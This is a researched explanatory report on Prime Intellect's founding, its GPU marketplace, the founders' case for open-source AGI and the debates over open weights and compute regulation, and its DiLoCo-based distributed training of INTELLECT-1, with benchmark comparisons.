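# Prime Intellect's founding, founders and goal of open-source AGI

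## The founders and the company they announced in April 2024

Prime Intellect is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Vincent Weisser, its chief executive, and Johannes Hagemann, its chief technology officer, announced it in April 2024 with a plan to pool computing power from around the world, use it to train models in the open, and give everyone who helped a share of their ownership. By 2026 the company was selling tools for training, testing and running models, which AI Engineer's conference profile *Vincent Weisser* calls an "open superintelligence stack". It also trains its own models with those tools, and the company says on the website of Intel Capital, a venture capital firm, that it ships "the exact same stack" to its customers.

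Prime Intellect's stated goal is open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general human-level ability whose weights, and ideally code and data, anyone can use. There is no agreed test for AGI. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that store what it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, which is called releasing open weights, other people can run the model on their own machines or modify it. Training and running a model takes processing power, called compute, most of which comes from graphics chips (GPUs) in data centers. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. For a big model, this stage can occupy thousands of GPUs at once.

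### The shortage behind the first product

The company began with a practical problem, the difficulty of renting GPUs. Nvidia's H100, the chip most AI developers wanted in 2023 and early 2024, was in short supply. Weisser described that market in February 2025 on *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The largest buyers paid extra to get chips first. A startup that needed a thousand GPUs to train one model had to sign a contract of about two years, because it could not rent them for only as long as the training took. Some young companies committed hundreds of millions of dollars this way.

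Many H100s were held outside the biggest companies. Weisser argued that Nvidia sent a good part of its supply to smaller clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda Labs because Google and Amazon, two of its largest customers, also design competing chips. The chips were spread across hundreds of clouds and thousands of data centers. Some startups had bought more than they could use, and a few billionaires had bought H100s by the tens of thousands. No single place listed which chips were available, so even two-person teams were writing their own software to check one cloud after another. Weisser and Hagemann found chips by going to the owners directly, and Weisser says they started the company because of the shortage.

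This is a founder's account, given a year later, of why his product was needed. It does fit what another founder said at the time. In the launch press release, Lennard Schmidt of Langdock, which makes AI software for office teams, named long contracts and limited access among the barriers the platform removed. The resulting business was a marketplace that listed other people's GPUs instead of buying its own, which is why Weisser compares it to Airbnb and not to a hotel.

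### What the founders had done before

Hagemann was the founder who had trained large models. He came from Aleph Alpha, a German company founded in 2019 that sells language models to businesses and governments wary of handing their data to someone else. Aleph Alpha says it runs the fastest commercial AI cluster in Europe. In its launch press release, Prime Intellect (2024) credits him with building Aleph Alpha's distributed training frameworks from scratch. Such software splits the training of one model over many GPUs and keeps them in step. The release also mentions a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference, but doesn't give the paper's title or specify whether the award came from the main conference or a workshop. His experience was close to what Prime Intellect needed, but the company wanted to train models across data centers over the ordinary internet,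 rather than inside one data center, where fast cables connect the chips.

Weisser came from cryptocurrency and medical research funding. He studied at CODE University of Applied Sciences in Berlin and, according to the notes for an interview on Podchaser, came to blockchain technology through design and software engineering. He co-founded dex.blue, an exchange where people could trade Ethereum tokens from their own digital wallets. Product Hunt's *Vincent Weisser*, which lists the products he has launched on that site, dates dex.blue to March 2019 and VitaDAO to June 2021. VitaDAO is a collective that funds research into aging. Weisser helped start it, served as one of its stewards, and worked on its fellowship and on a Longevity Prize. He also ran product, and later AI, at Molecule, a Swiss company that connects researchers with funders and supplied much of the infrastructure VitaDAO used.

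Gabriele (2026), who interviewed Weisser for his podcast *The Generalist*, credits him with helping to organize Zuzalu, a temporary community set up in Montenegro in 2023 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Gabriele also says that Weisser helped to unlock roughly $40 million for unconventional research, but doesn't give a breakdown.

### Decentralized science, and what carried over

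People in the movement behind VitaDAO call it decentralized science, a term for a fairly definite way of funding research. People buy tokens in a DAO (a decentralized autonomous organization, a group that holds its money on a blockchain and votes on how to spend it), and their votes count in proportion to the tokens they hold. Researchers submit projects. According to Molecule, once the vote closes, the DAO creates an IP-NFT, a unique digital token with an attached legal agreement that assigns rights in the research to the sponsor or the DAO, and the money goes to the laboratory. VitaDAO's grants were between $200,000 and $250,000. The members then jointly own an asset that they can license or sell if the research produces anything useful.

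Supporters see early funding as a DAO's main advantage. Conventional money tends to arrive only after a project has made some progress, according to Epicenter's *Vita DAO*, a podcast on which Weisser appeared as a steward. Stanford Law School's *Unlocking Scientific Innovation Through Decentralized Science* (2023) adds that public votes leave less room for fraud, and lists longevity, psychedelics, cryopreservation and hair loss among the subjects funded. That list also hints at a weakness. Karolinska Institutet's *Decentralized Science*, a largely sympathetic blog post from the Swedish medical university, suggests that the model may work best for futuristic subjects with an online following, and gives VitaDAO as its example. The post also says it is too early to judge the results.

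Much of Prime Intellect's original design resembles VitaDAO's, with a training run in place of the laboratory and a model in place of the patent. In both, strangers pool resources, receive ownership in return, and govern the result by some kind of vote. The founders listed "tokenizing and rethinking intellectual property" among their team's skills. They offered quick grants of compute, similar to VitaDAO's Fast Grants program, and named longevity drugs among the first scientific uses they had in mind. The analogy is weaker for ownership. A right in a drug patent is valuable because it excludes others, whereas anyone can copy open weights. In 2024 the founders proposed "programmable licenses" as an answer but did not explain the phrase.

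### When it began, and where the name comes from

Sources disagree about the founding year. Menlo Ventures, an investor since 2025, gives 2023. Weisser's recollection points to early 2024. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the marketplace launched two or three months into the company's creation, and a test version was live by April 22, 2024, which puts the start in January or February. He cannot have meant the July 2024 launch listed on Product Hunt, because that would put the company's creation around or after its April announcement. The 2023 date could still be right if there was an earlier private launch, or if the founders worked together for a few months before formally setting up the company.

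The date of incorporation should settle when the company was founded. Weisser describes the company as a Delaware C corporation, the usual legal form for an American startup. edgar.tools' *Prime Intellect raises $82.5M in private equity offering* (2026), an automated summary of a securities filing from July 2026, gives the legal name, Prime Intellect, Inc., but no date of incorporation. The form has a field for young companies to enter their year of incorporation, so the filing itself should show the year. For now, early 2024 has somewhat better support, because it comes from a founder's account tied to a datable event, while Menlo gives only a year.

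The name comes from *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel Roger Williams wrote in 1994. Weisser discussed it near the start of his March 2026 interview with Gabriele. In the book, a programmer named Lawrence tries to build a machine that can pass for human and ends up with one that has godlike powers. It applies Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics literally, so it makes everyone immortal and grants every wish. The other main character, Caroline, finds this life of ease empty. The Goodreads summary of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2006) describes her as forgetting the emptiness only in moments of violent exhibitionism. On the book's web page, Williams treats the plot as a case of a programmer getting the machine's goals wrong, without knowledge of later work on how to get them right.

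The name is an odd choice for this company, because the fictional Prime Intellect is a single system with power over everybody, and Weisser argued in the same interview that one superintelligence is much less safe than many. He can hardly have missed the novel's point, though, since the conversation went straight from the name to "the case for suffering", which is roughly Caroline's complaint.

### The four steps

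Prime Intellect (2024) laid out a four-step "masterplan" in the announcement both founders signed on April 22. Only the first step existed as a product.

The marketplace was live in beta and drew on more than ten GPU clouds. Customers had to apply for early access and could not yet rent several linked machines on demand, though the company promised groups of 16 to 128 GPUs or more soon. Weisser told *Fortune* that he hoped to open the marketplace to the public within weeks (Rowe, 2024, *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*). He wanted customers to rate each supplier for speed and reliability, "like finding a flight or hotel". At the July launch, the advertised price of an H100 started at $1.65 an hour.

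Step two was software for decentralized training, which means training one model across separate clusters with different kinds of hardware. The founders marked it as in development, wrote that they had begun testing early approaches, and acknowledged significant challenges. The rest of the plan depends on this step. Without it, the company has only a marketplace for renting chips, and people with GPUs in Berlin and Singapore cannot train the same model together. The launch material is inconsistent about whether the software was ready. Its opening lines describe researchers training models together across clusters in the present tense, and Rowe reported this as something the platform already did, but the status note in the plan is more reliable.

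The third step, training open models together, had no status note, and there was no model to show. The founders named three areas: language models, coding agents, and scientific models for drug discovery and materials. They wanted people to build the language models the way they build open-source software, improving and merging one another's versions so that nobody's compute is wasted, an idea they credited to the researcher Colin Raffel. They saw coding agents as a path to better reasoning and to economically valuable work. Researchers could apply to join and ask for free compute.

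The last part of the plan was the protocol, a network that would use methods from cryptocurrency to reward people for contributing compute, code or money and let them own and govern the models together. In the announcement, the company described nearly all of this in the future tense and said it was still exploring the governance part. The next day's press release went further and placed the protocol "at the core of the company's platform", though it was central only to the plan, not to anything a customer could use. Readers could already sign up to contribute compute or capital and "earn ownership in groundbreaking models", but a disclaimer below the invitation said the page was not an offer to sell securities.

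This last step also contains the only mention of AGI, in one sentence about building "towards aligned AGI that benefits all of humanity" (aligned means, roughly, that the system does what people want). The founders did not explain how a GPU marketplace and a set of community models would lead to AGI. In April 2024, they had a working marketplace and some early training experiments, and two of the steps were still only promises.

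### Why now, and for whom

When *Fortune* asked Weisser about timing, he cited Gemini, then the newest model from Google DeepMind. He said Google could not train it in one centralized cluster and had to spread the work out: "There's not enough compute in one place." If even Google lacked enough compute at one site, then everybody was heading toward training across sites, and a company that could do it with other people's machines would have an opening.

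The example shows that large developers need to train across several sites, but not that a startup can do so over the public internet. Hagemann conceded on The Cognitive Revolution the next year that the big companies have their own high-capacity cables between data centers, which Prime Intellect did not have. In April 2024, step two was a bet that better algorithms could make up for slow connections.

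Weisser also argued that university researchers lacked compute, while the large companies had it but worked behind closed doors. "There's no middle ground," he said. Rowe raised the fair objection that researchers might hold back from a platform where rivals can see their data and code. Weisser replied that many people want to build open models on principle, cannot get the compute from their universities, do not want to turn the work into a startup, and are "looking for a third model". He did not say how many such people there are, or address researchers who worry about losing an edge. But the marketplace did not depend on people committed to open models, because its customers only had to want cheaper GPUs.

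### The seed round

The company raised $5.5 million in a round led jointly by Distributed Global, which invests in blockchain and digital assets, and CoinFund, which has made similar investments since 2015. Compound and Collab+Currency also invested, as did Juan Benet, the creator of the storage network Filecoin, with his company Protocol Labs. The individual investors included well-known people in AI, such as Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Far more came from cryptocurrency, including Erik Voorhees of the exchange ShapeShift and people from Worldcoin, EigenLayer, Gitcoin and Coinbase's cloud business. Molecule's founders, Tyler Golato and Paul Kohlhaas, also invested.

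The investor list partly reflects who Weisser knew, and it doesn't by itself show what the company planned to build. Still, it agrees with what the company and its backers were telling people. The company opened its press release by stating that the money would go to building the protocol. Einar Braathen, a partner at CoinFund, described the attraction as "access to compute, optimized training and tokenized ownership", and of these, tokenized ownership is the one a cryptocurrency fund knows how to value. A company that planned only to resell GPU time, or to train models and sell access to them, would have had less reason to raise its first money from these firms. In the spring of 2024 the lead investors probably thought they were paying for the protocol, with the marketplace as the way to gather enough chips and users to make the protocol worth having.

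## Why the founders want open-source AGI and compute as a public utility

The April 2024 announcement spent one sentence on why any of this was worth doing. Power over the future of AI, Prime Intellect wrote, should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". The founders gave their reasons at length the following February, when Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked them to describe a good future with AI. Their answers came in pieces over more than two hours. Put in order, the argument is roughly this:

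1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will probably arrive within about ten years.
2. The worst outcome would be for a few governments, companies and individuals to control it while everyone else goes without.
3. Unless somebody builds an alternative, the world is heading for that outcome.
4. So people should develop AI in the open, and everyone should have access to both the models and the compute that trains and runs them.

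On the first premise, Weisser said that the forecasts by Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom he had read over the previous fifteen years were holding up surprisingly well. He expected superhuman coding and mathematics to come early and cures for all diseases much later, because biology is hard to simulate. He also thought unreliability would delay uses where mistakes have serious consequences, such as an agent that invests your savings and loses them one time in a hundred. For the third premise, he cited the internet, which he thought people had already lost to a few large platforms.

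The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Labenz asked Weisser for his p(doom), the probability he puts on AI causing a catastrophe for humanity, and Weisser declined to give one. He said people who quote a figure have often borrowed it from someone else and can't explain it. He also thought fear of extinction leads to bad policy, because people who worry about it call for a single world government, which he considers the bigger danger. Labenz put his own estimate at 5 to 95 percent, meaning that nobody had persuaded him either to relax or to give up. When Labenz asked whether things might still get out of control, Weisser compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and the internet, which caused upheaval but, he thinks, did far more good than harm.

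The comparison doesn't settle much, because steam engines and websites have no aims of their own, and people with a high p(doom) worry that a superintelligence might have them. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing her September 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AI progress, wrote that nobody yet knows how to specify what values such minds will have. If losing control of AI would be as bad as a few people controlling it, the founders' argument must also assume that opening everything up doesn't make loss of control more likely. The closest thing they offer to that assumption is a claim about numbers.

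### One superintelligence or a thousand

Hagemann told Labenz that the most dangerous outcome was a single superintelligence. Weisser still held this view in March 2026, when he told Gabriele that one superintelligence was more dangerous than a thousand. The idea is that many systems working for different people would keep one another in check, as states and companies do now. Weisser added that ordinary people cannot defend themselves against an AGI unless they have one too. Labenz found the idea of many systems appealing, and drew a comparison with drugs that are harmless in the leaf but dangerous once purified. He still doubted that the balance would be stable.

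His doubt seems right, because the argument addresses one danger much better than another. A thousand systems of similar strength could well stop any one of them from taking over, but they would be less useful against somebody who wants only to destroy, if destroying is easier than defending. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic summarizes a version of this worry from the researcher Michael Nielsen in his newsletter, *Import AI 409*. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence gives to whoever has it, including easier access to catastrophic technologies, and that this danger remains even if the systems do as they are told. On that view, more owners means more people who could do something terrible. And if developers train all thousand systems by similar methods, the systems may share the same faults, so having many of them would give less protection than it appears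 to.

Weisser's claim about numbers stayed the same between 2025 and 2026, but his account of what people need changed. In early 2025 he wanted everyone to have the models and a stake in the network that made them. The Index's *Building & Training Open AI Intelligence* (2025), the notes to a podcast he recorded that spring, describes superintelligence as a public good. By 2026, according to AI Engineer, he was arguing that access to weights means little if a handful of companies control the infrastructure for improving them. The later argument is better, because people who have only a finished model depend on its maker for the next one.

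The intended owner also changed. In 2025, Weisser talked about anyone in the world owning a piece of a superintelligent system. The company's 2026 funding statement, on Intel Capital's website, urges businesses to own their "learning loop", in which they keep training an open model on their own product, rather than rent it from closed labs. Owning the loop makes a business less dependent on OpenAI, but it doesn't give people outside the business any ownership.

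### The foundation, the company and the token

Labenz could not work out what kind of company Prime Intellect was. It is an ordinary corporation, but Weisser said the setup was meant to be closer to Ethereum, a network of computers with many owners that together keep a record of payments and run small programs. A nonprofit foundation supports Ethereum's development, hundreds of separate teams build on it, and anyone may copy the software and start a rival version. Weisser stressed that Vitalik Buterin could not shut Ethereum down even if he wanted to.

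Prime Intellect would have a similar foundation, which would govern the network and give grants to people developing it in the open. The company would be one contributor among many, and nobody would need its permission to supply or use compute. None of this existed in February 2025. Contributors to the company's training runs had donated their compute, and Weisser described them as more like friends and sponsors. He said the company was still finalizing the details.

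Labenz then asked whether there would be a token that people would earn by contributing compute and could sell or hold as a claim on governance. Weisser said the broader goal was a "fully tokenized" system but would not commit to a timetable. His main argument for it was that a currency backed by compute would be sounder than an ordinary one, and sounder than Bitcoin too, since its owner could get some use out of it. He expected governments to pay for basic incomes partly by inflating their currencies, which would send people looking for assets that hold their value.

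Backing a token with compute helps with a problem in the 2024 plan, which promised people ownership of models that anyone could copy. A GPU can do only one person's work at a time, so the right to use it is worth something even if the model running on it is free. But the founders also promised to make compute and intelligence "too cheap to meter", and if compute becomes almost free, a token that entitles its holder to a fixed amount of compute becomes almost worthless. A token that paid a share of the network's income could avoid this. Weisser may have meant something like that, but he didn't say how the backing would work.

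A network that pays tokens for compute would pay the most to whoever has the most GPUs, and the founders' complaint is that a few companies already have most of them. Rewards for code and ideas might offset that, depending on how many tokens a week of programming earned compared with a week of a thousand H100s. The founders didn't specify this, or explain whether voting power would depend on how many tokens someone held.

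### Utility, commons or marketplace

Weisser uses the term "public utility" several times in the interview and pairs it with "too cheap to meter". Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, used that phrase in 1954 to describe the electricity his listeners' children would have, but those children still paid by the kilowatt-hour. The founders don't call the plan a commons in either the 2024 announcement or *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), Prime Intellect's post about its second funding round. The Intelligent Internet white paper, from the project Labenz thought most like Prime Intellect, uses both "public utility" and "commons", and promises new coins for useful computing done "for the commons".

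The terms describe different arrangements. A public utility, such as a water company, supplies something everybody needs. It usually has to serve anyone who asks, and a regulator limits what it can charge. Customers don't have to own any of it. In a commons, such as a shared pasture, the users make and enforce the rules. In a marketplace, sellers offer what they like at whatever price they can get.

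Prime Intellect's compute business is a marketplace, and the planned protocol would have made it a larger one. Weisser wanted contributors to earn the highest possible return on their chips and users to pay the lowest possible price, with competition reconciling the two. Sacra's *Community-Owned AI Model Platform*, from a firm that researches private companies, also says the protocol turns model building into a market, and blocmates' *What Is Prime Intellect?*, on a cryptocurrency site, lists the "financialization of AI models" among its functions. The open models are closer to a commons, since anyone may use and improve them and using them doesn't deplete them. The network's governance would have been closer still if the foundation had let contributors write the rules.

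Very little of the design resembles a utility. Nobody has a duty to serve customers who can't pay, and no regulator sets the price. Weisser seems to use the term for something as basic as electricity that no company can cut off. That is a reasonable goal, but societies have mostly achieved it by regulating the supplier, and he distrusts regulators nearly as much as monopolies.

### Releasing what nobody can take back

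Labenz's main objection was that release is permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. The developer also can't be sure what the model will become capable of, because other people may train it further. He cited DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose R1 work had shown weeks earlier that further training could make mid-sized open models dramatically better at reasoning. Labenz suspected that the people who built those models would have greatly underestimated how good they could get. A model that looks harmless when it is released might therefore become dangerous a year later. He thought the main protection so far was that the models weren't very powerful.

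Weisser had already given part of an answer, saying that most people use technology lawfully and that society should concentrate on the small minority who don't. He also argued that openness improves security, because outsiders can find ways around a model's safeguards and then help to close them, as they do with the open software behind the internet and blockchains. But the comparison doesn't hold for the misuse Labenz was worried about, because people who run open-source software install security fixes to protect themselves, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a fix.

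Weisser also argued that openness allows oversight. He would not want to hand healthcare or his children's education to a system unless people could see the code, verify it and run their own tests. He called closed models black boxes and thought they should face stricter regulation than open ones. Labenz, who has a small investment in Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, replied that open models are almost as much of a black box. The weights help researchers, but nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code and conclude that the model will behave well.

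Later in the conversation, Weisser pointed out that users can at least read the reasoning of open models, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's. He admitted that this reasoning sometimes switches into Chinese or includes passages nobody can follow. Both men came close to a middle course. Labenz wanted researchers to have much deeper access to closed models, and Weisser said closed labs should open their code to a group of people who could test it thoroughly. That would provide much of the oversight without an irrevocable release. Transparency is therefore a strong argument for allowing inspection, but a much weaker one for letting everyone download the weights.

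### Regulating by counting chips

Governments that want to supervise the most powerful models have tended to start with compute, because chips are physical, expensive and usually housed together in large numbers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Clark observed in April 2025 that much AI policy assumes very few organizations can gather compute on the largest scale. He was writing about INTELLECT-2, a model Prime Intellect was then training with contributors on several continents. He wrote that if such models proved good and made money, loose federations of organizations could join the competition to build AGI.

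*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of the problem. It distinguishes two kinds of training that policymakers tend to confuse. In the first, a single organization trains a model across several of its own sites. In the second, volunteers or small firms contribute the compute and nobody is in charge. The methods are the same, but in the first case a government knows which organization to contact.

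Kryś and colleagues describe two ways around the rules. First, a developer could split one large training run into smaller jobs at different cloud providers, each below the threshold. Cloud companies might notice the jobs exchanging data, but newer training methods need very little exchange. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Second, a developer could make a model harder to switch off. Even after a powerful model's weights are published, running it on a large scale takes specialized chips in data centers, where a government can still intervene. A network in which strangers run the model for one another could remove that last point of control. Prime Intellect proposed to supply both the open models and the network. Kryś and colleagues also note that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralized, and in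 2025 Prime Intellect's runs still had a coordinator with an office in San Francisco, so the objection applies mainly to the company's plan.

Weisser replied that regulating compute is naive and dangerous, and cited the physicist David Deutsch, who likened it to regulating mathematics. When China banned Bitcoin mining, he said, the miners moved to the United States and elsewhere, and AI compute was already shifting to places with lighter rules, such as Malaysia and Singapore. He also argued that well-meaning developers obey regulations while bad ones ignore them. He called the AI Act one of Europe's worst ideas and said it had killed a European AI community that was already barely alive. He added that several influential supporters and funders of AI regulation, whom he didn't name, now regretted it. His judgment of the Act was early, since its first prohibitions had applied for only three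 days when the episode came out on February 5, 2025. Labenz was not keen on regulation himself, but he defended the last version of California's SB 1047, a failed bill that he said mainly required frontier developers to publish a safety plan and accept some scrutiny.

The mining example shows that one country's ban moves an industry abroad, but not that nobody can control chips, which are much harder to produce than mathematics. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 possible controls, fewer than two dozen plants made the most advanced chips as of 2023. This makes a register of chips feasible even if the eventual owners don't obey the law. The survey partly supports Weisser on another proposal, which would limit how fast chips can communicate outside an approved group. Training methods that need little communication are making such limits less useful.

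For now, the founders' critics have less to fear than either side's language suggests. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute behind the biggest models of the day. It concluded that such projects are unlikely to catch up this decade, but that they limit what regulation can reach if enforcement relies on large data centers. A rule aimed at the largest models could remain enforceable for some years, but one aimed at smaller models might not. If training over the internet stays that far behind, it also won't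 break up the concentration of power that the founders set out to prevent.

### METAGENE-1 and the case for defense

To improve safety, the founders propose speeding up technologies that protect people, so that defenders stay ahead of attackers. Buterin calls this d/acc, short for defensive or decentralized acceleration. The founders' example is METAGENE-1, a model for spotting pandemics early from genetic material in sewage. Weisser cited it as proof that AI can make the world safer, and Labenz called it one of the best examples of a defensive AI project he had seen.

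*METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the model. Hagemann co-wrote the paper with researchers from the University of Southern California and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which monitors wastewater for new pathogens. Over six months, the observatory and its partners collected sewage in several American cities and sequenced more than 1.5 trillion base pairs of DNA and RNA, the letters of the genetic code. About 55 percent of the fragments came from bacteria and 2 percent from viruses, and the classification software could not identify 41 percent. The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters to predict the next piece of each fragment. Training needed only 32 H100s, in four servers linked by a connection far faster than the public internet.

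A model that has learned what sewage normally contains will predict unfamiliar sequences badly, so a large error can serve as an alarm. The team tested this on 5,000 fragments each of sewage DNA, human DNA, mouse DNA and random letters. The average error was 1.24 for sewage and above 5 for everything else. In a separate test, the model saw 1,600 labeled examples and then had to identify fragments of viruses that infect humans. It scored about 93 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while the best competing model scored 88. These are good results, but they don't show that the model would detect the next pandemic, because the first test didn't try it on a new pathogen and the second used viruses already in databases.

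The case for the model's safety is that its abilities are limited. It takes in at most 512 tokens at a time, or around 2,300 base pairs at the dataset's average, while the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000. It learned from fragments of 100 to 300 base pairs, and nobody can give it instructions in words. Labenz described it as architecturally incapable of generating new pathogens. Liu and colleagues judge the risk minimal but say that larger models of this type could help someone design harmful sequences.

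Other narrow scientific models might pass the same test. Weisser said AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had enormous benefits and little potential for misuse, and he hoped to build a model of a living cell. He also listed an autonomous scientist, but Labenz doubted that the same protection would hold for it. Weisser said that humans would stay involved and that developers should build such systems in small steps, testing each before releasing it publicly. That is sensible advice, but developers can't supervise copies that other people have downloaded.

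Labenz also suggested making general models safer by storing dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model and publishing only the rest. Everyone could then have the model without, as he put it, the virologist. Hagemann thought this was possible but would probably make the model worse, because models don't naturally divide their knowledge by subject as they learn.

METAGENE-1 is safe to publish because it is good at one thing, while an AGI would by definition be good at nearly everything. The example supports releasing defensive tools, and the founders deserve credit for choosing to make one. But it gives little support to Weisser's broader claim in the same interview that the world would be much safer if all frontier models were completely open. In Hagemann's own paper, the team commits to a thorough safety evaluation before releasing any more capable version and leaves open whether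 larger models should be public at all.

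## From renting GPUs to training models across continents, 2024 to mid-2025

Prime Intellect opened its marketplace to the public on July 1, 2024, with GPUs from 12 clouds. In its launch post, Prime Intellect (2024) wrote that an H100 cost from $1.20 to $18 an hour depending on the provider, and that high-end GPUs often sat idle 20 to 50 percent of the time or more. Showing every offer in one place would let buyers pay less and owners earn money from idle chips.

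Weisser said on The Cognitive Revolution that suppliers included single data centers and the largest cloud companies, as well as the billionaires and startups with spare chips. Some startups were both customers and suppliers, putting their GPUs back on the platform in the weeks they weren't using them. He said TikTok had at times been one of the biggest suppliers to platforms like his, because it had bought more than 600,000 chips and didn't always have enough work for them.

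In his comparison with Airbnb, the hotels are companies such as CoreWeave, which borrow billions of dollars to buy GPUs and use the GPUs as security for the loans. But in July 2024 people could not yet list their own GPUs, and nearly all the suppliers were companies of that kind, so Labenz's comparison with Kayak, the flight search site, was more accurate. Prime Intellect also supplied some below-market compute of its own to get the marketplace started.

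The customers were mostly small. In its October update to investors, Prime Intellect (2024) reported that they had spent $332,000 that month, up from $248,000 in September, and that 524 customers had paid for the first time. Average spending was therefore at most about $630 per customer. Sales were growing quickly for a young marketplace, but at $2 an hour per GPU, the month's spending would rent roughly 220 GPUs around the clock. A large AI company would use more than that for a single experiment.

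At the public launch, a customer could rent at most eight GPUs on demand. By early 2025, Weisser said the limit was 1,000. To train one model on all of them, a customer still needed them in the same building, unless the company could get the second step of its plan, training across separate locations, to work.

### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, many copies of a model each read a different batch of text. Each copy works out a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that show how to adjust the parameters to predict the text better. The copies then average their gradients, all make the same adjustment, and move on to the next batch. According to Transformer, the chips may update one another several times a second.

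A gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at 4 bytes a number, each copy has to send about 40 GB at every step. The best data center links carry 3.2 terabits a second and could send that in a tenth of a second, while a 1-gigabit-a-second internet connection would take more than five minutes. Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model needed about 23 seconds to compute a step, so over such a connection its GPUs would have been idle more than 90 percent of the time.

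DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, comes from Google DeepMind. It has the copies talk far less often:

1. Every site starts from the same model, with weights θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for H steps and ends up with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its net change, and the k sites average the results: Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ).
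4. A second optimizer treats Δ as though it were one big gradient and updates the shared model. It has momentum, meaning that it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. The sites download the result and start again.

The net change has as many numbers as a gradient, so most of the saving comes from sending it rarely, and the rest comes from rounding. Sending 1-byte values instead of 4-byte ones cuts each exchange for the 10-billion-parameter model from 40 GB to 10 GB. With one exchange every 100 steps, that averages 0.1 GB a step, 400 times less than sending 40 GB every step. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes these settings for the actual run. It also mentions a 2,000-fold reduction, but that would take an interval of 500 steps, which the run didn't use.

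It isn't obvious that training should work when the sites go so long without communicating, and Hagemann called it an empirical result. His intuition was that the sites learn much the same things early in training, so averaging adds little, but later learn different things worth combining. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that training across eight sites did as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though its largest models had only 400 million parameters.

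### OpenDiLoCo

Prime Intellect released an open version of DeepMind's DiLoCo in July 2024. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, first repeated DeepMind's experiment with a model of 150 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Eight DiLoCo workers reached 13.73, compared with 13.68 for ordinary training with the same compute.

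The result was weaker at 1.1 billion parameters. Ordinary training reached a perplexity of 10.52 (lower is better), while four DiLoCo workers reached 10.76 when they synchronized every 125 steps and 11.14 when they synchronized every 500. The team suspected that larger batches caused the gap, because they meant fewer synchronizations for the same amount of text.

The international test used four workers, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, each with eight H100s rented from a different cloud. The connections ran at 127 to 935 megabits a second. Each worker trained alone for about 67 minutes, and then all four spent five minutes averaging. The paper reports utilization of 90 to 95 percent, which is excellent for machines on two continents. But this test used the 500-step interval, which had reduced the model's quality. Utilization measures how busy the GPUs are, and a model can improve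 less per hour than it would in one building even when they are very busy.

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect made its first serious attempt to train a model across continents from October 10 to November 22, 2024. It trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The run started with four servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, and grew to as many as 14 servers at once, for a peak of 112 GPUs in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia.

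Distance slowed training less than one might expect. After every 38 minutes of computing, an exchange between servers took a median of 103 seconds when they were all in the United States and 469 seconds when they were on three continents. The GPUs were therefore training about 96 percent of the time in the first case and about 83 percent in the second. Servers could join or leave without ending the run, although the others had to pause while a new one downloaded the model. When four of 12 servers dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy.

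Thirty contributors donated the machines. They included Hugging Face, SemiAnalysis, the model developer Arcee AI and many people known only by online handles. The heads of Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis were already investors. Each contributor needed a full server with enough memory to hold the whole model and everything needed to train it, so a gaming PC was not enough. At the marketplace's July prices of $1.50 to $4 an hour per GPU, running one server for all 42 days would have cost between $12,000 and $32,000.

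Jaghouar and colleagues compared the finished model with open models that companies trained in the usual way on similar amounts of text. The tests below cover exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and school science (ARC-Challenge). Meta released the four comparison models in 2023.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
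|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 54.8 | 82.6 | 59.8 |

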